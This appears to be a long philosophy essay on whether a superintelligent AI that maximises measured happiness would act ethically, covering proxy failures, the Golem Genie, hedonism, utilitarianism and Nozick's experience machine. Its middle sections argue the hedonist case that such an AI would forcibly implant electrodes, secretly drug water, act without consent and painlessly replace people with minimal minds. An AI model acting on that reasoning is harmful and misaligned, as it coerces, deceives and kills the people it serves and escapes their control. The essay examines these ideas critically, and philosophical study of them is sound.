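# Would an AI that maximises measured happiness be acting ethically?

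## The imagined AI and the ideas needed to judge it

Hedonism is the view that a life goes well only to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. The view is at least as old as Plato, and philosophers have often tested it by imagining devices that supply pleasure directly. One such device is a superintelligent AI, a machine far more capable than any human, whose only task is to make people as happy as possible. The AI uses simulated brains to work out what would score highest on some measure of happiness, such as the activity of dopamine or serotonin (two of the brain's chemical messengers), and then does it. For example, it might give people a drug, or rewire their brains if that scored higher.

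Even hedonists, who seem bound to approve of this machine, can object to it on their own terms, since a high dopamine reading may not mean that a person is happy. Other critics argue that happiness is not the only thing that matters, or that nobody may drug people against their will, however good it makes them feel. These objections are easy to confuse, so it helps to begin with exactly what the machine does.

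### What the machine does

Suppose the AI is dealing with one woman, Anna. It builds a brain simulation, a computer model that reproduces the workings of her brain closely enough to predict her experiences. It then lists the things it could do for her: find her a better job, cure her insomnia, put a drug in her drinking water, place an electrode in her brain. For each option, it runs the model forward and adds up her happiness over the rest of her life, using the measure its programmers chose. It then carries out the option with the highest total on the real Anna. If there are more people, it adds their totals together.

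A better job affects Anna's measured happiness indirectly and unreliably, through her commute, her colleagues and her mood on waking, while an electrode acts directly on what is being measured. So although the procedure doesn't favour drugs or surgery as such, it would probably select them sometimes. Producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain is called wireheading.

The imagined AI needs a measure of happiness because a programmer cannot simply tell a machine to make people happy. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) points out that programming languages contain no term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it. Defining it with other high-level human concepts does not help, because the definition must eventually be expressed as operations on the contents of a computer's memory. The programmer therefore needs a proxy, a quantity that the machine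 can measure in place of what the programmer cares about.

Proxies can go wrong in crude ways. John Danaher, discussing Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), retells several examples. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into a smile. If it is forbidden to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI with the goal of making people happy may put electrodes in their pleasure centres and leave them in a permanent "bliss loop". A hedonist cannot dismiss the electrodes as an obvious misunderstanding of the goal, because bliss might be happiness, whereas a paralysed smile plainly is not.

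Before its final step, the procedure produces only a forecast. A machine that stopped there and told Anna which option scored best would be an adviser, and she could ignore it. In another essay for IEET, Danaher mentions that some people think a superintelligent AI could remain in such a role, answering questions without any power to change the world. Most of the ethical trouble with the imagined machine comes from its power to act on the forecast.

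Maximising happiness "through brain simulation" is also ambiguous. In the description above, the simulation is a tool for prediction, like a weather model, and the happiness is meant to occur in Anna. But the phrase could also mean that the happiness occurs in the simulated brains themselves. Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, describes an AI of this second kind. It has hedonism as its final goal, and it fills the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to yield the most pleasure for the resources used. To do this, it runs digital minds in a state of euphoria and leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require.

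These two machines depend on different assumptions. The predicting machine needs an accurate model of Anna's brain, whether or not the model feels anything. The producing machine needs simulations that actually feel pleasure. If they feel nothing, it has filled the universe with things that have no value to a hedonist. Whether artificial minds can have lives that go well or badly is an open question. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, on many leading theories, some existing AI systems already have such lives, though they do not claim to have proved it. The predicting machine benefits Anna, while the producing machine uses her at most as a template.

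### The Golem Genie

The best-known similar thought experiment comes from Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce them throughout the universe until the end of time, without exceptions or second thoughts. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

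They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what its master tells it, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie is dangerous because it has "superpower" and "literalness". Superpower lets it reach its goals by efficient methods nobody expected. Literalness means it responds only to the precise wording of a rule, without the common sense a human servant would use to fill the gaps.

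Muehlhauser and Helm think a superintelligent AI would resemble the genie, though others dispute this. They prefer the term "machine superoptimizer", because people tend to associate the word "intelligence" with good character. A superoptimizer is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. It need not be honest, open to moral argument, or even sentient.

If such a machine's goal were pleasure, its behaviour would depend on how the programmers specified pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm go through several possibilities.

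Suppose the specification refers to the human brain. According to the cited neuroscience, certain brain regions, called hedonic hotspots, add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. The machine could use drugs, neurosurgery or nanotechnology to add the maximum gloss to everything people feel. Or, more simply, it could restructure their brains so that one easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground, gets all the gloss.

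If pleasure instead means any reward signal, whether in the dopamine system of a brain or the circuitry of a digital mind, the machine would not need human beings to maximise it. It could cover its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each with its reward signal set as high as it can go.

If pleasure in any mind counts, the result is similar, except that the enjoyment is real. The AI would create tiny digital minds that each repeat a single maximally pleasurable experience endlessly.

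Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of these worlds as a sign that pleasure is not the only thing we value. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, 2015) presents a case for student debates that starts from their paper and I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine". In this case, the machine hooks everyone up to a continuous supply of "chemical or neurological experiences", which makes it nearly the same as the AI that drugs Anna.

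The genie proves less against hedonism than it may seem to. Muehlhauser and Helm ask whether enforcing a theory everywhere would produce a universe we want, and they expressly stay out of the debate about the foundations of morality. A hedonist can answer that our wants are a poor guide to what is good. Some of the imagined worlds also count against hedonism more than others. A reward signal may be only a number in a register, with no pleasure attached, and a hedonist can readily agree that a universe full of such numbers is not good. The looping minds are much harder for a hedonist to reject, because by stipulation they contain exactly what hedonists say is good.

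### Theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means. The usual contrast is with wealth, which the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) classes as valuable only for what it leads to. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of well-being into three families.

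*Hedonism* is the view that well-being depends only on pleasure and suffering. On this view, an evening of chess is good for Anna only because she enjoys it. According to the entry *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, measured the value of a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration. The machine attempts the same calculation when it keeps a running score for Anna.

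*Desire theory* holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. If Anna wants to write a great novel, writing one makes her better off, but hallucinating that she has does not, however convincing the hallucination. This is also why thinking about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experience one likes, has led people towards this theory.

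*Objective list theory* holds that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. On this view, Anna benefits from learning the truth about her family's history, even if she never wanted to know it and it gives her no pleasure.

*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive division than this one, and on some hybrid theories friendship, for example, benefits only those who enjoy or want it. The rough division is still good enough for judging the AI. Theories other than hedonism can also lead to alarming machines. Muehlhauser and Helm consider a superoptimizer with the goal of satisfying human desires. They think rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground might be easier for it than building a world that fits the desires people have now.

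A theory of well-being does not determine what anyone should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that one could hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still forbid all interference in their lives for their own good. A hedonist might therefore believe that the electrode would be the best thing that ever happened to Anna, but that nobody may implant it unless she agrees.

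Applying hedonism to the AI also requires a theory of right action. The natural candidate is *hedonistic utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. On this view, leaving aside any further effects, a nurse with one dose of painkiller and two patients should give it to the patient whose pain it will relieve more, even if the other patient is her brother.

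### Four premises

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's entry *Consequentialism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks classical utilitarianism into eleven separate claims. Most pairs of them are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others, and this leaves the whole theory open to attack from many sides. The claim that the machine acts ethically comes apart in the same way. It needs at least these four premises:

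1. The measure tracks happiness, so that a higher score means that people feel better.
2. Happiness is the only good.
3. One ought to produce the greatest total of what is good.
4. One may produce it without the consent of the people affected.

If all four claims are true and drugging Anna scores highest, the machine should drug Anna. A critic can defeat this argument by refuting any one of the four. That would not by itself show that the machine acts wrongly, since another argument might support the same conclusion, but the machine's defenders would have to provide it.

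Unlike the other claims, the claim about measurement is mostly a question for brain science, and utilitarians don't have to accept it. Refuting it rules out a machine that maximises dopamine or serotonin, but not one with a better measure of happiness. Refuting the claim that happiness is the only good is a more serious objection, because even a perfect measure of happiness would then leave out something good.

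The premise about the greatest total requires the machine to keep going until no improvement is possible, whereas a "satisficing" utilitarian counts an act as right once it produces enough well-being. The premise also involves adding up well-being across people, including, in the classical version, people who do not exist yet. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that Richard Chappell co-wrote, calls this the total view: an outcome is better if it contains more well-being in total, whether because existing people are better off or because there are more people with good lives. This view is what lets the AI move so easily from drugging Anna to manufacturing digital minds. Someone who cares about average well-being, or only about people already alive, does not consider an outcome better just because it contains more people.

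For a strict utilitarian, the premise about consent is redundant. If rightness depends only on total happiness, then consent matters only through its effects on happiness, and the permission to act without it follows automatically. But many people agree that more happiness is better, and even that we should generally try to bring about as much as we can, while thinking that some ways of doing so are wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong's entry gives the standard example, Transplant, in which a surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing a sixth, who is in hospital for routine tests, and sharing out his organs. Most people would not allow this even if it produced the best result. Anna's case differs in an important way, since the machine acts for her benefit and not somebody else's. Whether that makes her consent less important is a separate question.

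### Outcome, act and agent

"Acting ethically" can also mean more than one thing. *Types of Utilitarianism* describes a patient whose permanently runny nose makes her life slightly worse. The only treatment has a 1 per cent chance of curing her and will otherwise kill her. Her doctor gives it to her, and she is cured. The act was right if we judge it by its actual results, since the outcome is as good as it could have been, but it was badly wrong if we judge it by what the doctor could reasonably expect. Even if the act was right, nobody should admire the doctor, who was reckless.

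One can also judge an act wrong without blaming the person who did it. In Sinnott-Armstrong's entry, a woman buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, who dies when the bus crashes. Some utilitarians say that she did the wrong thing but deserves no blame for it.

The imagined AI might be in the doctor's position. Suppose it raises everyone's serotonin on thin evidence that serotonin has anything to do with feeling good, and people do become very happy. A hedonist should be glad of the outcome, but whether the act was right depends on whether we judge it by its result or by the evidence the AI had. The way the AI decides also matters. Utilitarians mostly advise people to rely on ordinary rules against lying, stealing and killing rather than calculate totals before each decision, because people calculate badly. The AI calculates everything, so its defenders have to claim that its simulations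 are good enough to make this safe.

Some utilitarians, whom the textbook calls hybrid utilitarians, hold that praise depends on whether someone intends good results as well as on the results themselves. An AI whose final goal is a serotonin reading does not aim at anyone's happiness, even if it produces a lot of it. An AI that somehow aimed at happiness itself would have a better claim to praise. But a superoptimizer may feel nothing, and it is unclear whether a machine that feels nothing could deserve praise or blame at all.

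## The hedonist case for the machine

Even if the machine measures Anna's happiness perfectly, its defender still has to show that happiness is the only good, that we ought to produce as much of it as possible, and that Anna's refusal does not matter in itself. Hedonistic utilitarians have defended these claims for more than two centuries, and several of them have considered devices very similar to the electrode in Anna's brain.

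### Why pleasure might be the only good

Jeremy Bentham began *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by declaring that nature has put mankind under two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hedonism* distinguishes two claims in his opening sentences. The psychological claim is that only pleasure and pain move us, and the ethical claim is that only pleasure has value and only pain or displeasure has the opposite of value. The machine's defender needs only the ethical claim. If Anna learns Greek for reasons that have nothing to do with pleasure, that counts against Bentham's psychological claim, but it does not show that learning Greek does her any good apart from the enjoyment.

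One argument for the ethical claim starts from how we know that anything is good. When Anna gets into a hot bath on a cold night, she doesn't need a theory to know that something good is happening, because its goodness seems to be part of how it feels. People who doubt that knowledge is good in itself, by contrast, can't settle the question by examining some knowledge. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* argues that we observe the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain directly, and that the rest of ethics consists in finding out what leads to them. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, defends a more cautious version, in which a severe pain gives the person who feels it evidence that it is bad in some way, and similar considerations suggest that every pleasure is good in some way.

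This gives hedonists one good that is very hard to doubt, but it does not show that there are no others. Introspection reveals only experiences, so if friendship had some value beyond the experiences it brings, Anna could not expect to find it by examining how she feels.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher whom many modern utilitarians treat as their best guide, thought his readers would agree, on reflection, that only conscious experience is ultimately desirable. A library might contain the answer to every scientific question but stand on a planet where nobody lives or will ever arrive. If it burned down, it is hard to say what of value would be lost. Hedonists infer that knowledge is valuable only because of what it does for minds, and they say the same of beauty, freedom and achievement.

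The library example supports only the claim that experience is all that matters, and Sidgwick needs the further claim that only the pleasantness of experience matters. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart illustrates the gap in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), written with his critic Bernard Williams. Smart suggests that for John Stuart Mill, pleasantness works roughly like *x* in the product *x* × *y* × *z*, where *y* and *z* stand for other qualities of the experience. If *x* is zero, the product is zero. Someone with Mill's view can therefore agree that the library and a joyless life are both worthless, while denying that the most pleasant life is the best one.

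Hedonists usually defend that step by explaining away the other qualities. Bentham thought the children's game of pushpin was as good as poetry if it gave the same quantity of pleasure. Most people think poetry is better, but Smart shows that a hedonist can account for this without giving poetry any value of its own. Pushpin soon becomes boring, while poetry can give pleasure for a lifetime and develop its readers' imagination, which they can use to benefit others. Bentham called this tendency to lead to further pleasures fecundity. Similarly, a discontented inventor may be worth more to the world than his placid brother, because his discoveries allow thousands of other people to live placidly. On this account, we have learned to admire whatever usually produces happiness, and have come to mistake it for something good in itself.

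Sidgwick's broad account of pleasure also helps the hedonist. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) read him as counting any feeling that intelligent beings at least implicitly recognise as desirable when they have it. This includes serenity and delight in a proof as well as bodily pleasures. A machine with a correct measure would therefore look for the feeling that Anna would find most desirable while having it, which need not be an endless version of scratching an itch.

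Under this definition, a being can feel pleasure without being clever enough to recognise it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek compare this to a mushroom, which can be called poisonous even if nobody ever eats it. A mouse's pleasure therefore counts, and so would the pleasure of a very simple artificial mind.

### From Anna's good to the greatest total

Even if pleasure is the only good, the machine's defender must explain why anyone should maximise it impartially. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than any other's. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) defended this principle in *The Point of View of the Universe*. In a review, Bart Schultz thought the book might be the most significant defence since the nineteenth century of act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its own consequences rather than by whether it follows a generally useful rule.

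Singer and de Lazari-Radek base their argument for impartiality on the origins of our moral beliefs. We would expect evolution to make us favour ourselves, our children and people who might return a favour, whether or not such favouritism is justified, but not to make us care about strangers who can do nothing for us. So they think that evolutionary explanations undermine self-interest as a guide to what we ought to do, but do not undermine universal benevolence.

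Singer and de Lazari-Radek apply their evolutionary argument to a case of Derek Parfit's. After a shipwreck, you can save either yourself or a stranger who has longer to live. Parfit thinks you have sufficient reason to save yourself, since the outcome would be only slightly worse. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that your reason looks stronger only from your own point of view, because the stranger has more years of happy life to lose. They call their argument persuasive but not decisive, and Parfit agrees that it has some force.

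They are also unusually frank about how demanding the principle is. Their critic Brad Hooker had said that a person does nothing wrong by choosing the sorbet flavour she likes least. They reply that her choice is wrong, though "not very wrong", because she brings less pleasure into the universe than she could have and nobody else gains. They admit that many people will find this absurd, and suggest that we reserve moral criticism for cases where more is at stake.

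The reasoning about the sorbet also applies to Anna, because it works at any scale. If it is slightly wrong to forgo a spoonful of extra pleasure, it is very wrong to forgo decades of bliss, unless providing them does comparable harm elsewhere. On this view, a machine that could make Anna ecstatic but instead finds her a better job has let her down badly.

In *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (1998), Torbjörn Tännsjö defends the theory as a whole, by how well it explains the moral judgements we still hold after careful reflection, because he thinks there are no knock-down arguments in philosophy. He accepts that the theory will contradict some of those judgements. He also rejects the idea that personal autonomy is good in itself, and he is not persuaded by Robert Nozick's experience machine argument. To refute Tännsjö, a critic therefore needs to show that some other theory does better overall,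 not merely that the AI's behaviour seems wrong.

### Smart's electrode operator

Smart took his example from an experiment by the psychologists Olds and Milner, who inserted electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to pass a current. With the electrode in certain regions, a rat would neglect its food and in some cases press the lever every few seconds for hours. Smart imagined a bald man with several electrodes in his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. He asked whether all our ethical planning should culminate in this, and his immediate answer was "Surely not."

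Smart then tried to find a hedonist reason for that answer, but each one failed. Ordinary sensual pleasures often spoil later ones, but an electrode might bypass the bodily processes responsible. People might enjoy the electrodes so much that they neglected everything else and the human race died out, so he supposed that they used them only in the evenings, after a full day's work. He then supposed that medicine, engineering and agriculture had become so good that most people could use the electrodes most of the time, without hunger or disease. He concluded that a pure hedonist would have to call this the society towards which we have been striving.

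A hedonist recommends poetry over pushpin because of its fecundity, meaning that it leads to more pleasure, but by the same standard the hedonist should recommend stimulating the brain with an electrode over poetry. Smart saw that this usual defence of the higher pleasures might fail "in a world made safe for electrode operators".

An AI could make the world safe in this way. *Wireheading Done Right*, a sympathetic essay on altering one's own reward system, lists the problems with crude methods. Drugs such as amphetamines and opioids weaken in effect with repeated use, and stopping causes anxiety or depression. Electrical stimulation apparently avoids both problems, but mice that can stimulate themselves neglect food and sleep, and so do some people. A machine that feeds Anna, washes her and keeps the current at the right level removes most of these problems.

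Smart had reservations about the result. He noticed that if someone told us we would be forced to become electrode operators from tomorrow, we would be displeased today, even if we knew we would be perfectly contented afterwards. He compared this to a cable car ride. Hanging over a precipice, he fervently wished he had never got in, but he had known when he bought the ticket that he would feel this way, and he would have been annoyed if the operator had refused him. Our feelings about an experience beforehand can be better or worse than our feelings during it.

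Smart thought we hesitate to call the electrode operator happy because the word does more than describe. To call someone happy is partly to say that they are contented and enjoying themselves, and partly to approve of their being in that state. The operator fits the description, but we withhold the approval. Smart believed that ultimate moral principles express attitudes, so he was willing to leave two utilitarians disagreeing about the electrode. Tännsjö believes that moral principles are true or false, so he must hold that at least one of them is mistaken.

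A hedonist can use Smart's distinction to defend the machine. Anna's horror at the prospect counts as a bad feeling, but it lasts only until the current starts. It doesn't indicate how good the current will feel, so the machine should subtract it once and continue adding up the other feelings.

### Adding up Anna's two lives

For example, suppose Anna's ordinary life gives her a net 10 units of happiness a day, and the electrode would give her 100. Forcing her to have the operation causes terror and humiliation worth 9,000 units of unhappiness, enough to cancel about two and a half years of her ordinary happiness. For simplicity, assume that nobody else notices and that she would live equally long either way.

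| Time Anna has left | Ordinary life | Forced stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 500 | −4,000 |
| 100 days | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 year | 3,650 | 27,500 |
| 40 years | 146,000 | 1,451,000 |

Each day with the electrode gains her 90 units, so it takes 9,000 ÷ 90 = 100 days to make up for the distress. Force produces more total happiness if Anna has more days left than the one-time loss divided by the daily gain. If the distress were ten times as bad, it would take 1,000 days, still less than three years. If her friends missed her and lost 30 units a day between them, the daily gain would fall to 60 and the break-even point would rise to 150 days, though the machine might then have reason to give the friends electrodes too.

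Forty years of ordinary life are worth 146,000 units to Anna. With the electrode, she reaches that total in 1,550 days, even after subtracting the distress. The machine would therefore force the operation on her even if it were certain to cut her remaining life from forty years to five.

Persuading Anna to have the operation would be better than forcing her, as long as it took the machine less than 100 days. If it took a month, she would miss 30 days of bliss, or 2,700 units, but avoid 9,000 units of distress. Secretly putting an equally effective drug in her water would be better still, since it would cause neither distress nor delay. Her consent matters here only as a way of avoiding distress, and many people would say that this is what is wrong with the calculation.

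Tännsjö has accepted much harder cases. He counts differences in well-being that are too small for anyone to notice, and he accepts that enough of them must eventually outweigh anything. So it could be right to torture one person to make a very large number of already happy people imperceptibly happier. Tännsjö calls this the "ultra repugnant conclusion" and says he did not seek it, but he still finds hedonistic utilitarianism more plausible overall than its rivals. Anna's case should trouble him far less, because she gains enormously from her own suffering.

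Tännsjö treats the theory as a standard of right action, not a method for making decisions. But the usual utilitarian warning against calculating is weaker when the agent is a superintelligence with an accurate model of Anna's brain.

Sidgwick, considering a human version of the problem, thought that unusually capable people might sometimes be justified in secretly breaking the rules that everyone else should follow. Singer and de Lazari-Radek defend him. They report that Hooker, who believes that right and wrong depend on the best public rules, concedes that what is right for someone far more intelligent than everyone else may not be right for people of ordinary intelligence. The imagined machine would qualify for such an exemption if any agent does.

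### Why the machine would replace Anna

So far the machine has been improving Anna's life, but a total hedonist must also ask whether the resources that keep her alive would produce more happiness if used elsewhere.

Suppose Anna's brain runs on 20 watts, and the machine could build a minimal mind, with no memories, plans or senses, that feels as much pleasure as Anna does when stimulated but needs only 0.01 watts. The 0.01-watt figure is invented, since nobody knows whether such a mind is possible. The power that runs Anna's brain would run 20 ÷ 0.01 = 2,000 minimal minds, each producing 100 units of pleasure a day, as she does. If the machine killed Anna painlessly and gave her share of the power to the minimal minds, the total would rise from 100 units a day to 200,000. This calculation leaves out the resources needed to build the minds, but over a long enough future they hardly matter.

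The machine also does not need to be certain that the minimal minds feel anything. If it puts the probability at only one in a hundred, the expected total is still 2,000 units a day, twenty times what Anna provides. A machine that maximises the expected total would replace her at any probability above one in 2,000.

The extra pleasure need not be intense, either. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers what happens if each further improvement to an experience takes more resources than the last. Robots expanding through space to maximise pleasure would then do better by dividing their resources among many mediocre experiences than by making every planet as blissful as possible, although they would move back towards higher quality if their time to expand were limited. On Anna's scale, suppose that a mind with a tenth of the pleasure needs only a hundredth of the power. Her 20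 watts would then support 200,000 of these minds, with ten times the total pleasure of the 2,000 blissful ones.

This is a version of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which holds that for any large population of people with excellent lives, a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Tännsjö (2002) defends this conclusion in *Why we ought to accept the repugnant conclusion*. On his view, a world with more total happiness is better, and a large enough population of sentient beings will have more in total even if each has little.

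Replacing Anna follows from three views that a total hedonist already holds. Pleasure is the only good, so nothing else about Anna gives the machine a reason to keep her alive. Pleasure is equally good whoever has it, so it doesn't matter that the new pleasure belongs to somebody else. And the pleasure of beings who don't yet exist counts too, so the machine can make up for ending one life by starting others.

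The same reasoning has long applied to animals. An article on Oxford University Press's blog explains that hedonism implies there is nothing wrong with painlessly killing a mouse and replacing it with one exactly like it. Singer was once more willing to accept this view for such animals than for people, but reading Sidgwick later led him to accept hedonism in general. A hedonist can still point out that people, unlike mice, dread being killed and mourn one another. But hedonism counts this dread and grief as further suffering to weigh against the happiness gained, and a machine that replaces everyone at once and without warning causes neither.

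### Which hedonists accept replacement

David Pearce, a British philosopher who has written about engineering happiness since the 1990s, argues in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) that classical utilitarians seem committed to converting all accessible matter and energy, including people, into "utilitronium", his word for hedonium. The conversion would spread outwards at close to the speed of light. It may be thousands of years away, but that doesn't weaken the commitment, because utilitarians have no reason to care less about pleasure just because it comes later.

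Pearce also questions whether our dislike of the idea should count for much. He suspects that people recoil mainly because the bliss would not be *theirs*. But nobody complains that an orgasm lasts too long because they lose their sense of self during it. If such a state were vastly more intense and could continue indefinitely, it is unclear why anyone in it should want it to stop. The comparison applies less well to Anna than to the minds that replace her, because she may be willing to lose herself for a few minutes only if she expects to come back.

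However, Pearce (1995) bases his own programme in *The Hedonistic Imperative* on a form of negative utilitarianism rather than on classical utilitarianism. Negative utilitarianism gives priority to removing suffering over producing happiness. As he describes the view, we have no further duties once nobody suffers. The machine would then have a strong reason to cure Anna's misery, but no duty to make her ecstatic and no reason to replace happy people with hedonium.

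The obvious objection is that killing everyone painlessly would also end suffering. Pearce replies that only humans or their successors could ever relieve the suffering of wild animals, so human extinction would leave most of the problem in place. This reply fails if the machine kills the animals too, as an all-powerful one could. Simon Knutsson argues that negative utilitarians are no worse off here than anyone else, since arguments at least as convincing count against utilitarians who give happiness and suffering equal weight. He quotes Dale Jamieson, who wrote in 1984 that many philosophers rejected total utilitarianism because it seemed vulnerable to the replacement argument.

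Smart resisted for a different reason. He observed that if a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, then we ought ideally to reduce the human population and breed sheep, keeping just enough people to look after them. The same argument applies to contented fish or beetles. Smart found this "hard to agree to", and suspected that most of his readers shared his preference for complex and intellectual pleasures. Someone who gives weight to that preference can reject hedonium, but has moved from Bentham's position towards Mill's. Smart also reassured his readers that nobody would ever have the slightest chance of getting such a plan adopted, but that reassurance does not apply to the imagined machine.

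Other hedonists can keep their theory of well-being but count only the people who already exist. This protects Anna from replacement but not from the electrode. Rachels would reject this restriction because he argues that the pleasure of potential persons also matters morally. Or a hedonist could discount repeated pleasures, so that the two-thousandth identical mind adds less than the first. But then variety matters as well as pleasure, and the machine's critics will ask why variety is the only other thing that matters.

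### Pearce's gradients of bliss

Pearce's main proposal is to raise the level around which a person's mood normally varies while leaving the variation in place, rather than to aim at uniform ecstasy. He calls the result "gradients of bliss", and would use genetic engineering to achieve it, with drugs in the meantime. In *Superhappiness*, a 2008 talk published on the BLTC website, he imagines descendants whose worst moments feel better than our best. Someone who prefers Beethoven to Brahms could keep that preference. Bad news would still lower a person's mood, so the drop could still serve as a warning.

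Pearce considers wireheading a legitimate choice for those who want it, but only one option among many. He objects that it is "effective but indiscriminate", since it gives the same reward whatever happens. A permanently ecstatic person cannot tell a good plan from a bad one by how it feels, so Pearce doubts that wireheading is compatible with intelligence. He also expects people in such a state to leave fewer descendants, and parents to choose children who are happy but capable. He therefore thinks even strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients of bliss for the foreseeable future.

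These reasons are all practical, and they depend on people having to run the world, which the imagined AI does for them. Anna does not need good judgement if a superintelligence makes her decisions, and natural selection does not matter if the machine controls who is born. Suppose that on Pearce's plan Anna's happiness varies between 60 and 100 units a day and averages 80. The electrode provides a steady 100, so Pearce's plan gives her an average of 20 fewer units a day. Singer and de Lazari-Radek's principle applies here as it did to the sorbet, but with far more at stake.

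The answer would be different if variation increased total pleasure. Perhaps bliss becomes flat without contrast, or rich and active minds can feel pleasures that minimal minds cannot. But Pearce notes that the rat at the lever apparently doesn't need lows to enjoy the high. If gradients of bliss did contain the most pleasure, the machine would choose them for that reason, and would abandon them as soon as it found something more pleasurable.

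A strict maximiser has one good reason to go slowly. Pearce worries that a civilisation might get stuck in the first attractive form of bliss it finds and never discover a much better one. The same risk should matter to a machine that maximises total happiness over all future time. It might keep Anna at 80 units for a century while it searched for a state worth 10,000. But this would only be a delay, and Anna would have no assurance that she would still be there at the end.

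Pearce also suggests a compromise, which he calls inelegant but effective. The hedonium could spread outside the region where people live, leaving an island of minds that enjoy gradients of bliss. He thinks most people would not mind if some rock on the far side of the moon became hedonium. A satisficing utilitarian, who asks only for enough happiness, could gladly accept the compromise, since the island takes up a negligible part of the universe.

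A strict maximiser has reason to take even a negligible share of resources from the islanders. If ten billion people live on the island, their brains alone use 200 billion watts, which could run 20 trillion of the invented minimal minds. Those minds would have 2,500 times as much pleasure as the islanders. The machine would leave the island alone only if clearing it would lose more pleasure than this, for example because the inhabitants could fight back and endanger the rest of the project. They could not do that against a machine as powerful as the one in the thought experiment.

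## The argument that happiness is not the only good

A total hedonist would let the machine replace Anna because, on that view, pleasure is the only thing of value in her life. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, observes that few philosophers today are hedonists, and thinks the main reason is a single thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

### Nozick's machine

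Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines scientists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are really floating in a tank. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While you are in the tank, you don't know that you are there. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and he expects you to refuse.

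Nozick gives three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. The first is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. If Anna wants to teach her son to swim, the machine can give her the experience of teaching him, but he still won't be able to swim. The second is that we want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in the tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, neither kind nor cruel, and Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". The third is that the machine limits us to a world that people have made, with no contact with any deeper reality. He notes that some people take psychoactive drugs in the hope of this contact, while others regard the drugs as small experience machines.

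Nozick then improves the machine to see whether anything would still be missing. A "transformation machine" makes you into whatever sort of person you would like to be. A "result machine" produces in the world any result you would have produced. A superintelligent AI that cured every disease and finished everyone's projects for them would come close to being a result machine. Nozick finds even these devices disturbing, because they live our lives for us.

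Readers have found different arguments in the passage, and Feldman, in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), suggests that it may work as a kind of Rorschach test. The version that has done the most damage to hedonism is the one that Bramble sets out:

1. Plugging in would not be best for you.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for you.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

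When Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), he wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He rejected the reading that he infers premise 1 from the fact that we would refuse to plug in. That would be a poor inference, since people often refuse things that would be good for them, such as a visit to the dentist. Bramble concludes that the question "Would you plug in?" is only a way of getting us to see that life in the tank would not be best.

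### Which premise hedonists deny

Most hedonists deny premise 1. They think that a life in the tank would be best for you, and that our reluctance comes from something else. Perhaps we worry that the machine will break down, that fanatics will storm the building, or that the scientists will turn evil. Perhaps we dislike the thought of wires in our skulls, or prefer whatever we are used to. Bramble answers that these feelings explain why we would not plug ourselves in, but don't settle whether plugging in would be best. He thinks most people still answer no when asked whether it would be best for a stranger, in a case where nothing goes wrong.

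That reply is a little hasty, because the same feelings could also distort our judgement about the stranger. Our moral views could distort it too. If we think it selfish to abandon one's family for a tank, we may confuse "she ought not to do it" with "it would be bad for her". Nozick tried to prevent this confusion by letting everybody plug in, but it is hard to set aside a moral concern even when the thought experiment tells us to.

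Other hedonists accept that plugging in would be bad for you and deny premise 2. Feldman proposes a "truth-adjusted" hedonism, on which a pleasure adds more to your life when you take it in something true. The novelist in the tank enjoys a success she has not had, so her pleasure counts for less. This version escapes Nozick's argument by letting truth matter, though only as an adjustment to pleasure. It would not help defend the imagined AI, which adds up pleasure regardless of what the pleasure is about. It is less clear how the adjustment applies to Anna's electrode, which makes her ecstatic without giving her any false beliefs.

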